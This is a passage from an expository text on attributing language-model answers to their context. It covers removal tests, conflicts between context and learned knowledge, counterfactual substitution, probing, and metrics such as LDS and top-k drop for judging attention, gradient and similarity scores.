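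A low similarity means little on its own, because two answers to the same intact prompt also differ. A tester can measure this ordinary variation by generating $m$ new answers $R_j$ from the full context and $m$ answers $R'_j$ from the shortened one, and comparing both sets with the original response:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{sim}(R_j, R) - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{sim}(R'_j, R)$$

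If the average similarity is 0.93 for the full context and 0.90 for the shortened one, the removal accounts for a difference of 0.03, not 0.10.

If the right answer is known, checking whether the new answer is correct avoids the problem of paraphrase. Trinh and colleagues prefer correctness to likelihood because it shows whether the model can apply a piece of knowledge, while likelihood reflects its confidence in particular tokens. But correctness can't show which context caused a mistake. Suppose the model misreads passage 3 and answers "1928", then answers "1930" without that passage. Both answers are wrong, so the measure stays at zero. Checking whether the new answer matches the original would detect the change.

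Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. If removing part of the context changes ten of 100 answers from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two points although 18 answers changed. For some of their control questions, Yuan and colleagues therefore report both the net loss and the share of answers whose correctness changed in either direction.

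## When the model already knows the answer

Suppose the Harnfield bridge were real, and one model had learned its opening date in training while another had not. Given the same passages, both models answer "1931" with probability 0.95. The tester then removes passage 2, which gives the date. The model that learned the date still answers "1931" with probability 0.90, so its log-probability falls by ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.05 nats. The other model's probability drops to 0.05, so its log-probability falls by 2.94 nats. The passage supports the answer equally well in both cases, but its leave-one-out score is more than fifty times as large for the model that never learned the date.

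*Parametric knowledge* is what a model learned in training and can state without the context. In a removal test, it acts like another copy of the passage that the tester can't delete. The table gives all four combinations of the two sources.

| Model learned the date | Passage 2 in the prompt | Probability of "1931" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| no | yes | 0.95 | 2.94 |
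| yes | no | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| no | no | 0.05 | −2.94 |

If the model already knows the date, removing the passage lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.05 nats. Removing the learned date and keeping the passage would not lower it at all. Each source looks dispensable when removed alone, yet a model with neither gives the answer only 5% of the time. Shapley values would divide the total rise in logit from having both sources, 5.89, into 3.32 for the passage and 2.57 for the learned date. A tester can't compute them for an ordinary prompt, because that would take a second version of the model that never learned the date.

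### Unneeded or uncredited

A score of 0.05 for a supporting passage has two possible explanations. The model may not have used the passage, in which case the score is correct. Or it may have taken the date from the passage and relied on memory only once the passage was removed, in which case the score fails to credit a passage the model used. The test can't distinguish these cases, because seeing what the model does without the passage doesn't show whether it used the passage when it was present.

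The difference matters to someone checking the evidence for an answer, but not to someone who only wants to shorten a long prompt, since dropping the passage has little effect on the answer under both explanations. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that `df.append()` works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library. If a model learned this in training, the passage gets a low score. Software that discards low-scoring text would then remove the passage, which the user needs to check the answer because the advice holds only for some versions of the library.

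### Teaching a model the answer

Removing a single fact from a trained model is hard, but researchers can add facts by training it further. Trinh and colleagues did this to see how attribution scores change once a model knows what its context contains. They used WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity that comes with two collections of documents. They trained three models on one collection and held out the other, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy with no context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 53.8% to 96.8% for a Qwen 3 model of the same size.

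They then built a dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, with a context for each of 1,987 questions. Each context has six segments, three from the training collection and three from the held-out one. GPT-4o picked the segments most relevant to the question and joined them into a continuous document with a marker at the start of each segment. The researchers therefore know which segments the model saw in training.

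Their first measure is the combined score of sufficiency and necessity described earlier, for the top $k$ segments. They calculate it on the original model, before the extra training. A separate measure compares the ranking of segments before and after the training, using rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO} = (1 - \rho) \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ segments that the two rankings have in common. With $\rho = 0.5$, the value Trinh and colleagues chose, the top segment carries half the weight. Identical rankings have an overlap of 1, rankings that differ only in the order of their top two segments have an overlap of 0.5, and unrelated rankings of six segments would average about 0.33.

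| Method | Overlap: Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 32B | Combined score ($k = 3$): Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The lowest overlaps are barely above what unrelated rankings would give. TracLLM had the highest combined score in seven of the nine combinations of model and $k$, but its rankings were among the least stable. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM all calculate their scores from the probability of the response, and these scores shifted downward after the training. TokenShapley instead compares the model's internal vectors for the response and the context, and the distribution of its scores changed only slightly. Some of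 the figures are noisy. For example, TokenShapley's combined score on Llama went from 0.16 to 0.33 to 0.13 as $k$ rose from one to three.

Whether an unstable ranking is a fault depends on what the test is meant to measure. Trinh and colleagues argue that a segment that contributes to an answer still contributes if the model also knows its content, so its rank shouldn't change. But if the test is meant to show which text a particular model needed, a correct method should give different results for a model that has learned half of the segments.

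Trinh and colleagues also adapted all four methods, not just AttriBoT, to label low-scoring segments as already known to the model and the rest as supplied by the context. The best result was 52% accuracy, and random guessing would get 50%. Such a result is likely because the test uses only questions that the retrained model answered correctly with no context and the original model got wrong. The retrained model can answer these questions without any of the six segments, whichever collection they came from, so removing any of them should change little. The correct labels also record where a segment's text came from, not whether the model used it, so a held-out segment that the model ignored still counts as context.

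### Replacing a fact with a false one

Removing a passage doesn't force a choice between the passage and the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues force one by editing the passages to contradict what the model said. Their procedure, called counterfactual value substitution, has four steps:

1. Ask a question with the retrieved passages in the prompt, and find a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. It is usually a year.
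2. Replace that number everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false number, count the answer as coming from the context. If it repeats the original number, count it as coming from memory. If it gives neither, leave it undecided.

The test skips any number that also appears in the question, because the model could read it there. In one case the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered 1037, with two citations to those passages. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967 and the same model repeated the date. The second answer is obviously wrong, but it shows that the model followed the passages.

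The main experiment used 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with long answers, and five passages per question. The table gives the share of decided answers that came from memory.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | From memory | 95% interval | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 6 of 498 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 27 of 417 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 38 of 456 |
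| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 426 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 56 of 420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 70 of 446 |

The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, though the intervals for the three largest overlap. Larger models store more facts, which is probably why they answer from memory more often. Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so the training data or method matters too. On two other datasets, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had rates of 4.5% and 2.4%, but these are based on only four and three answers, respectively.

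The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference to the rate, which was 9.1% with one passage and 7.7% with ten. But the rate rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to cite, so it makes more cited claims that could be wrong.

An early version of the test gave much higher rates of answering from memory because Abbas and colleagues had edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might say 2029 in the body, and a model that answered "2016" from the heading was counted as answering from memory. They found the problem when human judges disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them because of unedited titles. Editing the titles too, and dropping cases where the original number also appeared in the question, cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2%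 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Any substitution test will overstate the use of memory if the original value remains somewhere in the prompt.

### Which scores predict the result

Substitution needs a new answer for every claim, so a cheaper score that predicts its result would be useful. Abbas and colleagues tested ten candidates on the same answers. They rated each by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from memory ranks above a randomly chosen answer from the context. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The averages over the six models for eight of the ten scores were:

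| What the score compares | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities at the disputed number, with and without the context (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | 0.79 |
| Uncertainty at the disputed number, with and without the context (entropy) | 0.79 |
| Perplexity of the answer, with and without the context (ConSens) | 0.70 |
| Log-probability of the whole sentence, with and without the context | 0.67 |
| Log-probability with only the cited passages kept (sufficiency) | 0.67 |
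| Largest leave-one-out score of any passage | 0.61 |
| Log-probability with the cited passages removed (necessity) | 0.59 |
| Whether a passage implies the claim, according to a separate model | 0.51 |

The scores at the top are computed only on the token that carries the disputed number, so the rest of the sentence can't dilute them. In practice the tester wouldn't know which number to check. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in the answer and kept the most suspicious, AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

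Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite on that model, with 64 random removals per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507, with an interval from 0.413 to 0.605, so it did no better than chance. The largest leave-one-out score did slightly better on the same claims, at 0.541. They explain that deleting a passage reduces the support for every possible value at once and doesn't make the model choose between them.

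This comparison is somewhat unfair to deletion, as Abbas and colleagues partly acknowledge. None of the methods in their table was designed to detect answers from memory. A leave-one-out score describes the original prompt, in which the passages agree with the model's memory, whereas the substitution label describes a prompt in which they disagree. A removal method could therefore be right about what the model needed in the original prompt and still fail to predict whether the model would follow the passages or its memory when they conflict.

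Checking whether the cited passage implies the claim fails for a different reason. A model that answers from memory tends to cite a passage on the same subject, and the checker then rates the claim as well supported. The edited passages contradicted the claims from memory, yet the checker gave those claims an average rating of 0.329, compared with 0.214 for claims that followed the passages. Three other checkers did little better.

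### What a model knows and what it uses

Even the best scores in the table mostly detect whether the model knows the fact. With the context present, the model's confidence in the number did not help identify the number's source. On five of the six models, the AUROC of that confidence was indistinguishable from 0.5, because a supporting passage makes the model confident whether or not it already knew the fact. The useful signals were the model's probabilities without the context and how much the context changed them.

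Abbas and colleagues then divided the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers by whether it could give the number with no passages at all:

| Could the model give the number unaided? | Followed the edited passages | Repeated the original number | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 191 | 29 | 13.2% |
| no | 199 | 6 | 2.9% |

The model was more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it already knew the number. Based on the counts, a yes-or-no check of whether the model knows the number has an AUROC of 0.67 on these claims. But when the model could have answered from memory, 87% of its answers still followed the edited passages. The AUROC of the best signal fell from 0.78 to 0.65 among the claims the model already knew. A detector is most needed on these claims because they include almost all of the answers from memory.

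Low base rates make matters worse. Suppose a service flags claims that may have come from memory, so that readers check them more carefully. If missing such a claim is $c$ times as costly as flagging a sound one, and a share $P$ of the flags are correct, the average benefit of a flag is $cP - (1 - P)$. This is positive only if

$$P > \frac{1}{1 + c}$$

If a false flag is as bad as a missed claim, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are correct. The highest share for any of the six models was 45%, so flagging did more harm than good. If a missed claim is three times as bad, more than a quarter is enough, and flagging would cut the total harm by 32% for the largest Qwen model but by 7% or less for each of the others. Abbas and colleagues conclude that separating what a model used from what it knew remains an open problem.

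### Where substitution goes wrong

Substitution keeps every passage in place, but it has weaknesses of its own, and the most obvious is the choice of false value. A model may reject a wildly wrong date simply because it is wildly wrong. Abbas and colleagues moved the dates by three different distances:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
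| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The smaller model answered from memory more than three times as often with the farthest dates as with the nearest. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the result as resistance to contradicting evidence, and consider the small change in date the closest to a fair test of where an answer came from. The headline rates in their main experiment are for the middle distance.

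A model may also notice the edit and report it. The largest Qwen model did so in 140 cases, about a quarter of its answers. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the passages' date in 2029 and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The 7-billion-parameter model reported an edit once. The largest model objected 43 times even when the dates moved by only two to five years, so it wasn't only rejecting impossible dates. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the context because they state the false date. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators labelled 120 of this model's answers, and their majority label differed from the automatic one on 20. In 15 of those, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the annotators attributed the answer to memory. An answer that states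 one date and argues for another draws on both sources, so neither label fully describes it.

Some answers give neither date, and the procedure can't label them. These undecided answers made up between 19% and 24% of cases. The largest Qwen model had about 545 cases, of which 420 received a label and 56 counted as memory. Its memory rate would be 33% if every undecided answer came from memory and 10% if none did. The undecided answers may well resemble the labeled ones, but there is no way to tell from this test.

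The test also covers only claims with a number in them, and how often a model keeps its learned answer depends on the kind of claim. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models false statements that contradicted what they had learned about a person, building or artwork. These figures come from text prompts, though the models can also read images. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL kept its learned answer in 3% of conflicts about a celebrity's birth year, 14% of those about an occupation and 35% of those about which country a building is in. For Ministral-3-14B the figures were 7%, 60% and 91%. Dates aren't always the easiest to override, since Ministral kept its answer in 54% of conflicts about when a building was completed. A rate measured on years therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for names and places.

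The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of this. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models factual questions using several kinds of prompt, each containing one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence, from 450 questions in the first two columns and 100 in the last.

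| Model | False sentence, then the question | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five did so every time. The first column also shows that three large commercial models almost never resisted a false sentence given on its own. This is a reason for caution about the trend in Abbas and colleagues' results, which might suggest that models much larger than 14 billion parameters would answer from memory far more often. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because a single blunt sentence gives the model little other information, while five edited passages contain many details that may conflict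 with the new value.

Jeripity Venkata thinks this kind of detail explains why two earlier experiments got such different results. Models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time in a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, but followed one about 96% of the time in a 2024 experiment by Xie and colleagues. The 2021 experiment changed only one name in the passage, so the surrounding details still fitted the original name. The 2024 experiment used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Jeripity Venkata's own experiment didn't vary this, so his explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, Abbas and colleagues' method, which changes only one number, probably makes models look more reliant on memory than they are with coherent documents.

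The apparent authority of the source also matters. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) gives an example in which the context says the colour is purple, the model's memory supports green, and the response varies between high-authority and low-authority framings of the same claim. Editing a passage from a respected publisher may therefore give a different result from editing one from an anonymous forum, even if the model relied on both equally before the edit.

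One way to avoid the conflict is to replace the real people and places in a document with invented ones, so the model can't answer from memory, but this has drawbacks too. *MemoReason* (2026) tested nine models on real and fictitious versions of the same material. On questions whose answers come straight from the text, all nine did worse on the fictitious version, and the difference was significant for six. A model that does worse with invented names may not treat the rewritten document as it treated the original.

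The most serious problem is that a contradiction may change how the model processes the prompt. Paraselli and colleagues traced what happens inside models when a text prompt contradicts a known fact. Certain early layers normally retrieve facts about a person or building when the model processes the name. If the name's tokens attend to a contradicting statement, those layers contribute less, and the model tends to follow the statement. When the researchers blocked that attention, the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. The shift largely disappeared when they also restored the output those layers produced before the blocking, which is good evidence that the attention affects the answer through those layers.

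In the original Harnfield prompt, the passage agrees with the model's memory, so it may not suppress recall. The model might have recalled 1931 from memory there, and switched to the passage only because the edited date conflicted with its memory. Substitution would still count the original answer as coming from the context. Paraselli and colleagues studied conflicts and didn't test whether an agreeing passage also weakens recall, so how often this happens is unknown.

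### Comparing the model's internal states

An alternative that needs no contradiction is to look at the model's internal vectors with the passage and without it. Yu and colleagues do this with a method they call Computational Reality Monitoring, after the psychological study of how people tell memories of real events from things they imagined. At layer $\ell$, they take the vector for the last token of the prompt with the context, $h_\ell^c$, and without it, $h_\ell^0$. They then measure how far the context moved the vector along a chosen direction $v_\ell$:

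$$\text{shift}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^c - h_\ell^0,\; v_\ell \rangle$$

The direction is the one along which these differences vary most over 100 calibration examples. This gives one number per layer for roughly ten to twenty layers. A simple classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

The passages were 250 short extracts from Wikipedia. Half were from before March 2017, so the models had probably seen them, and half were from after February 2018. Across nine models, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best method that used only the probability of the passage's text. Adding features from the model's output changed the classifier's result by less than 0.01 on average. Abbas and colleagues tested only signals in the output, so the models' internal vectors may contain information about the source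 that those signals lack.

The result is weaker evidence about sources than it may appear, because a model that saw a passage in training didn't necessarily answer from memory. Yu and colleagues say their method can't show which source produced any single answer. The extracts also differ in age, so the classifier may respond to signs of a text's age. A control with passages on similar topics lowered the AUROC by at most 0.06 but didn't remove the age difference. On another dataset, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of documents having different origins, but such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart, so the failure still needs an explanation.

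Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, come closer to labelling the source itself. They object that tests based on contradictions mix up where an answer came from with how a model settles a conflict, so they built examples in which only one source was available. They selected names from Wikipedia passages and tested in three ways whether a model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it, and otherwise they left the name in so that the model had to read it. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two cases using the model's internal vectors. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe that used the vectors at the first word of the answer had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.92, while classifiers given only the passages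 reached about 0.65 to 0.67.

They then applied the probe to questions for which both sources were available, which is when a removal test gives its ambiguous low score. The probe labelled 87.1% of these answers as coming from the context. This is close to the 87% of known answers that followed the edited passages in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, which used a quite different method. Together the results suggest that when a model knows a fact and also has a passage that states it, the answer usually comes from the passage. A low leave-one-out score would then more often mean that the test missed a passage the model used than that the model ignored the passage.

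The probe's labels could be wrong, however. It labelled 92% of answers as coming from memory when the passage was irrelevant, so it wasn't simply detecting whether the prompt contained a passage. But its score fell to 0.72 when an unrelated passage contained the right answer word for word. For some of the 87%, the probe may therefore have detected only that the answer's words were in the prompt.

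## Using removal to judge attention, gradient and similarity scores

Removal tests need many runs of the model, so researchers look for scores that take less computation. Attention weights and gradients come from one or two passes through the model, and text similarity doesn't use the model. To test whether a score identifies the text the model relied on, researchers usually remove the sources it ranks highest and measure how far the probability of the response falls. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* states the premise of this test, that a source influenced a response if removing it would substantially change what the model generates.

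### Two ways to mark a score

Let $\tau$ be a method that gives each source $s_j$ a score $\tau_j$, and let $T_k$ be the $k$ sources with the highest scores. The *top-k drop* is the fall in the log-probability of the response when the tester removes all $k$ together:

$$\text{drop}_k(\tau) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q)$$

A larger drop means that the method found sources that mattered more. The measure ignores how the method scored everything outside the top $k$.

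The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) takes all the scores into account. The tester draws $m$ random ablation vectors and runs the model on each shortened context. For each vector, the method's prediction is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain:

$$\hat{f}_\tau(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \tau_j v_j$$

The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities $f(v)$. If there are no ties, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of the $i$-th vector, it equals

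$$\text{LDS}(\tau) = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

A perfect ordering gets 1 and a random one gets about 0. Only ranks count, so the tester can compare attention weights, cosine similarities and drops in log-probability without converting them to a common scale.

Suppose a five-sentence article about the Harnfield bridge leads a model to answer "1931" with probability 0.89. The numbers below are illustrative.

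| Sentence | Attention | Similarity | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Harnfield bridge is the town's best-known landmark. | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 2. It opened to traffic in 1931. | 0.40 | 0.55 | 3.39 |
| 3. The council had approved the money in 1928. | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| 4. Before that, a ferry crossed the river. | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 5. Workers repainted the bridge in 1990. | 0.17 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

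Attention and leave-one-out rank sentence 2 highest. Removing it lowers the probability to 0.03, a top-1 drop of 3.39. Similarity ranks sentence 1 highest because it names the bridge, but removing that sentence gives a drop of only 0.17. For $k = 2$, attention and leave-one-out pick sentences 2 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability to 0.01, a drop of 4.49. Similarity picks sentences 1 and 5, and removing them leaves a probability of 0.79, a drop of 0.12.

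The next table gives the results of six random removals, with each method's predicted sums.

| Sentences kept | $f(v)$ | Attention | Similarity | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.70 | 3.53 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.45 | 3.38 |
| 2, 3 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 3.36 |
| 1, 4 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 1.75 | 0.12 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1.25 | −0.04 |

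The leave-one-out sums put all six contexts in the right order, so the LDS is 1. For attention, the squared rank differences add up to 10, giving 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. For similarity they add up to 32, giving 0.09. Attention matched leave-one-out on both drops but has a lower LDS, partly because it gives sentences 1, 3 and 5 together a higher sum than sentences 2 and 3. It also reverses the order of the contexts with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, which lowers its LDS even though few testers would care about the difference.

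### The first comparison

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both measures in 2024 to compare ContextCite with four other ways of scoring sentences. They took up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets (TyDi QA, Hotpot QA and CNN DailyMail) and responses from two models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Phi-3-mini. They measured the drop for $k$ = 1, 3 and 5. One baseline was leave-one-out scoring. The other three were:

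- *Attention*: the attention that the response's tokens give to each token of a source, averaged over all heads and layers and then added up over the source.
- *Gradient norm*: how fast the response's log-probability would change if someone slightly altered the embeddings of the source's tokens, measured by adding up the absolute values of the gradient.
- *Similarity*: the cosine similarity between embeddings of the source and of the response sentence, computed by a separate model.

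ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat all four baselines. Attention came close to it on Llama 3 but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so someone who had tested only Llama 3 might have concluded that attention was good enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried a third model, Mistral 7B, and more elaborate baselines, none of which did as well as ContextCite. One of these, attention rollout, multiplies attention weights through the layers to follow influence that passes from token to token.

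Attention, gradient and similarity scores take less compute than removal, but we should expect each to fail sometimes. Similarity is the same whichever model wrote the response, so it can't reflect what a particular model did. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be small even if removing the whole source would have a large effect. For example, if the model is nearly certain of "1931", slightly altering the sentence with the date may hardly change the probability. Attention shows how much weight the model gave to earlier positions when processing a token, but not how it used the information from them.

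Doubts about attention scores are older than these models. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* cites a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, who found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and that one could often change the weights without much effect on the output. It also cites a paper from the same year by Serrano and Smith, who found that gradients predicted the effect of setting an attention weight to zero better than the weight itself did.

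### Learning which attention heads to trust

Averaging attention scores over a transformer's hundreds of heads weights them all equally. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* illustrates the problem with a question about Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in an American football game. Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards and listed all three of his distances. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25" in the article, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. The average was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

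AT2, the paper's method, instead fits one weight per head to the results of random removals. If $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to source $s$, averaged over the response's tokens, the score is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Training starts from the averaging baseline, where the weights $\theta_{\ell h}$ are equal, and adjusts them to maximise the correlation between the summed scores and the logits of the response. It removes tokens by hiding them from attention in every layer. The sources in training are single tokens, but the learned weights also work for whole sentences.

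The test measured the top-5 drop and the LDS on 400 examples from each dataset. AT2 beat average attention and the gradient norm on both measures. It performed about as well as separate ContextCite-style fits, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. Phi-3.5-mini's attention weights therefore did contain information about which context mattered, but averaging them equally had obscured it. The largest learned weights are mostly in the middle layers for Phi-3.5-mini and spread across the layers for Llama 3.1. This may be why averaging over all layers hurt Phi-3.5-mini more, though the experiment didn't test that.

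Once trained, AT2 was also more than eight times as fast as a single backward pass, which is the least that a gradient takes.

### Comparisons from 2026

Yan and colleagues tested a simpler use of attention. They average all the heads in the last third of the layers and add up the attention on each source. For questions about documents, the model received 15 quotes, about ten text passages and five images. The researchers hid the two quotes that each method ranked highest and subtracted the drop from hiding two random quotes. They also measured agreement with human annotators by AUROC, here for ranking the quotes marked as evidence above the rest. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni:

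| Score | Extra runs per question | Drop per token beyond random quotes | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0 | 0.216 | 0.763 |
| Attention, last third of layers | 0 | 0.351 | 0.829 |
| Attention, trained head weights | 0 | 0.374 | 0.815 |
| Leave-one-out | 16 | 0.368 | 0.721 |
| ContextCite | 33 | 0.389 | 0.743 |

The two measures rank attention and removal in nearly opposite order. Leave-one-out and ContextCite agree least with the annotators, but hiding the quotes they rank highest harms the response about as much as or more than hiding those that attention ranks highest. Yan and colleagues conclude that the passages a model depends on only partly overlap with those a person marks as evidence. One could reasonably prefer attention here for finding passages that support an answer for a reader, but removal is the better choice for finding what would change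 the answer.

Yan and colleagues chose their attention settings, including which layers to average, using video questions to Qwen2.5-Omni. With the same settings on MiniCPM-o 4.5, attention had only about a quarter of the removal methods' effect on documents, and less than half the effect of embedding similarity. Training the head weights on removals raised attention's effect to 96% of leave-one-out's. About four fifths of the trained weight was on heads outside the last third of the layers. Like the results for Phi, this suggests that averaged attention can fail without warning on a new model, and that a small set of removal tests on that model is the way to check for this.

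Attention scores also depend on the length of a source, because they are summed over its tokens. Among the 15 quotes, attention scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with quote size, compared with 0.09 for leave-one-out and 0.14 for ContextCite. Dividing the attention scores by the number of tokens overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.60. With the trained weights, the correlation was 0.08 without any adjustment for length.

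Removal can also show whether a refinement improves a score. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* tested adding a graph that follows influence through earlier parts of the response. The test perturbs the input according to the scores and measures the area under the resulting curve, so the tester doesn't have to choose a single $k$. A smaller area is better. For two 8-billion-parameter models and 500 examples from two datasets, adding the graph improved the five underlying scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

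### Methods marked by their own kind of test

If removal is the standard, methods that use removals have an advantage. ContextCite fits a sum of scores to the results of random removals, and the LDS checks how well a sum of scores orders such results. No method, including ContextCite, can beat leave-one-out scoring at $k = 1$.

Trinh and colleagues raise this objection after comparing four methods on three models. These are their results on TyDi QA for two of the models:

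| Method | Llama 3 8B: top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS | Qwen 3 8B: top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 126.6 | 0.97 | 61.7 | 120.0 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 51.6 | 0.88 | 99.8 | 146.4 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 51.8 | 0.64 | 50.2 | 147.3 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 47.3 | 0.39 | 49.8 | 140.3 | 0.56 |

ContextCite had the highest LDS for all three models on all three datasets, as the objection predicts. But on Qwen it also had the worst top-5 drop, so the two measures disagree more than Trinh and colleagues suggest when they call the rankings similar. LDS is computed from random removals that leave about half of the sentences, while a top-5 drop on a 166-sentence article leaves nearly all of them. A method can therefore predict the effects of one kind of removal well but not the other.

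For Llama, AttriBoT's top-1 drop was much smaller than ContextCite's. This is odd because AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores, and exact scores could not give a smaller drop than ContextCite at $k = 1$. Either AttriBoT's approximations missed the most important sentence, or the experiment removed text differently when scoring and when testing. In both cases, the gap is weak evidence about leave-one-out scoring itself.

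Trinh and colleagues propose a different standard, which combines how well the top segments preserve correct answers with how stable the ranking is after the model learns some of the material. It ranks the methods differently from the older measures. On Qwen 3 8B with $k = 3$, for example, TokenShapley comes first with 0.47, although it has the lowest LDS in the table. This difference is weaker evidence against the older measures than it seems, because Trinh and colleagues computed the new standard on their cybersecurity questions and the drops and LDS on other datasets. The new standard also still relies on removal, because its accuracy component comes from removing the top segments and from keeping only those. It differs in what the tester measures in the output.

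A comparison can also be unfair if one method's scores lead the tester to keep more text than another's. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes metrics that set the same target probability of keeping text for every method. With the amount of text controlled, the methods still picked out different kinds of evidence, which a single ranking would hide. Some found a small set of words sufficient for the output, some covered a broad range of words that the output depended on, and some gave high scores to many words indiscriminately.

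### What the standard inherits

Any flaw in the removal test carries over to its evaluation of attribution methods. A method that correctly identifies a supporting passage can get a top-1 drop near zero because the context contains a copy of the passage or because the model knows the answer from training. A method can also get credit for a sentence whose content didn't matter if removing that sentence leaves a pronoun without its referent.

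The LDS also assumes that effects add up, which is false when an answer needs two passages together. Across all four combinations of keeping or removing the two passages, even the best additive scores predict a medium probability when only one is present, although the actual probability is as low as with neither. The rank correlation can then be at most 0.82, with ties given average ranks. The same limit applies when the two passages are copies of the same fact. A low LDS can therefore mean that the scores are bad or that no set of additive scores could describe the response.

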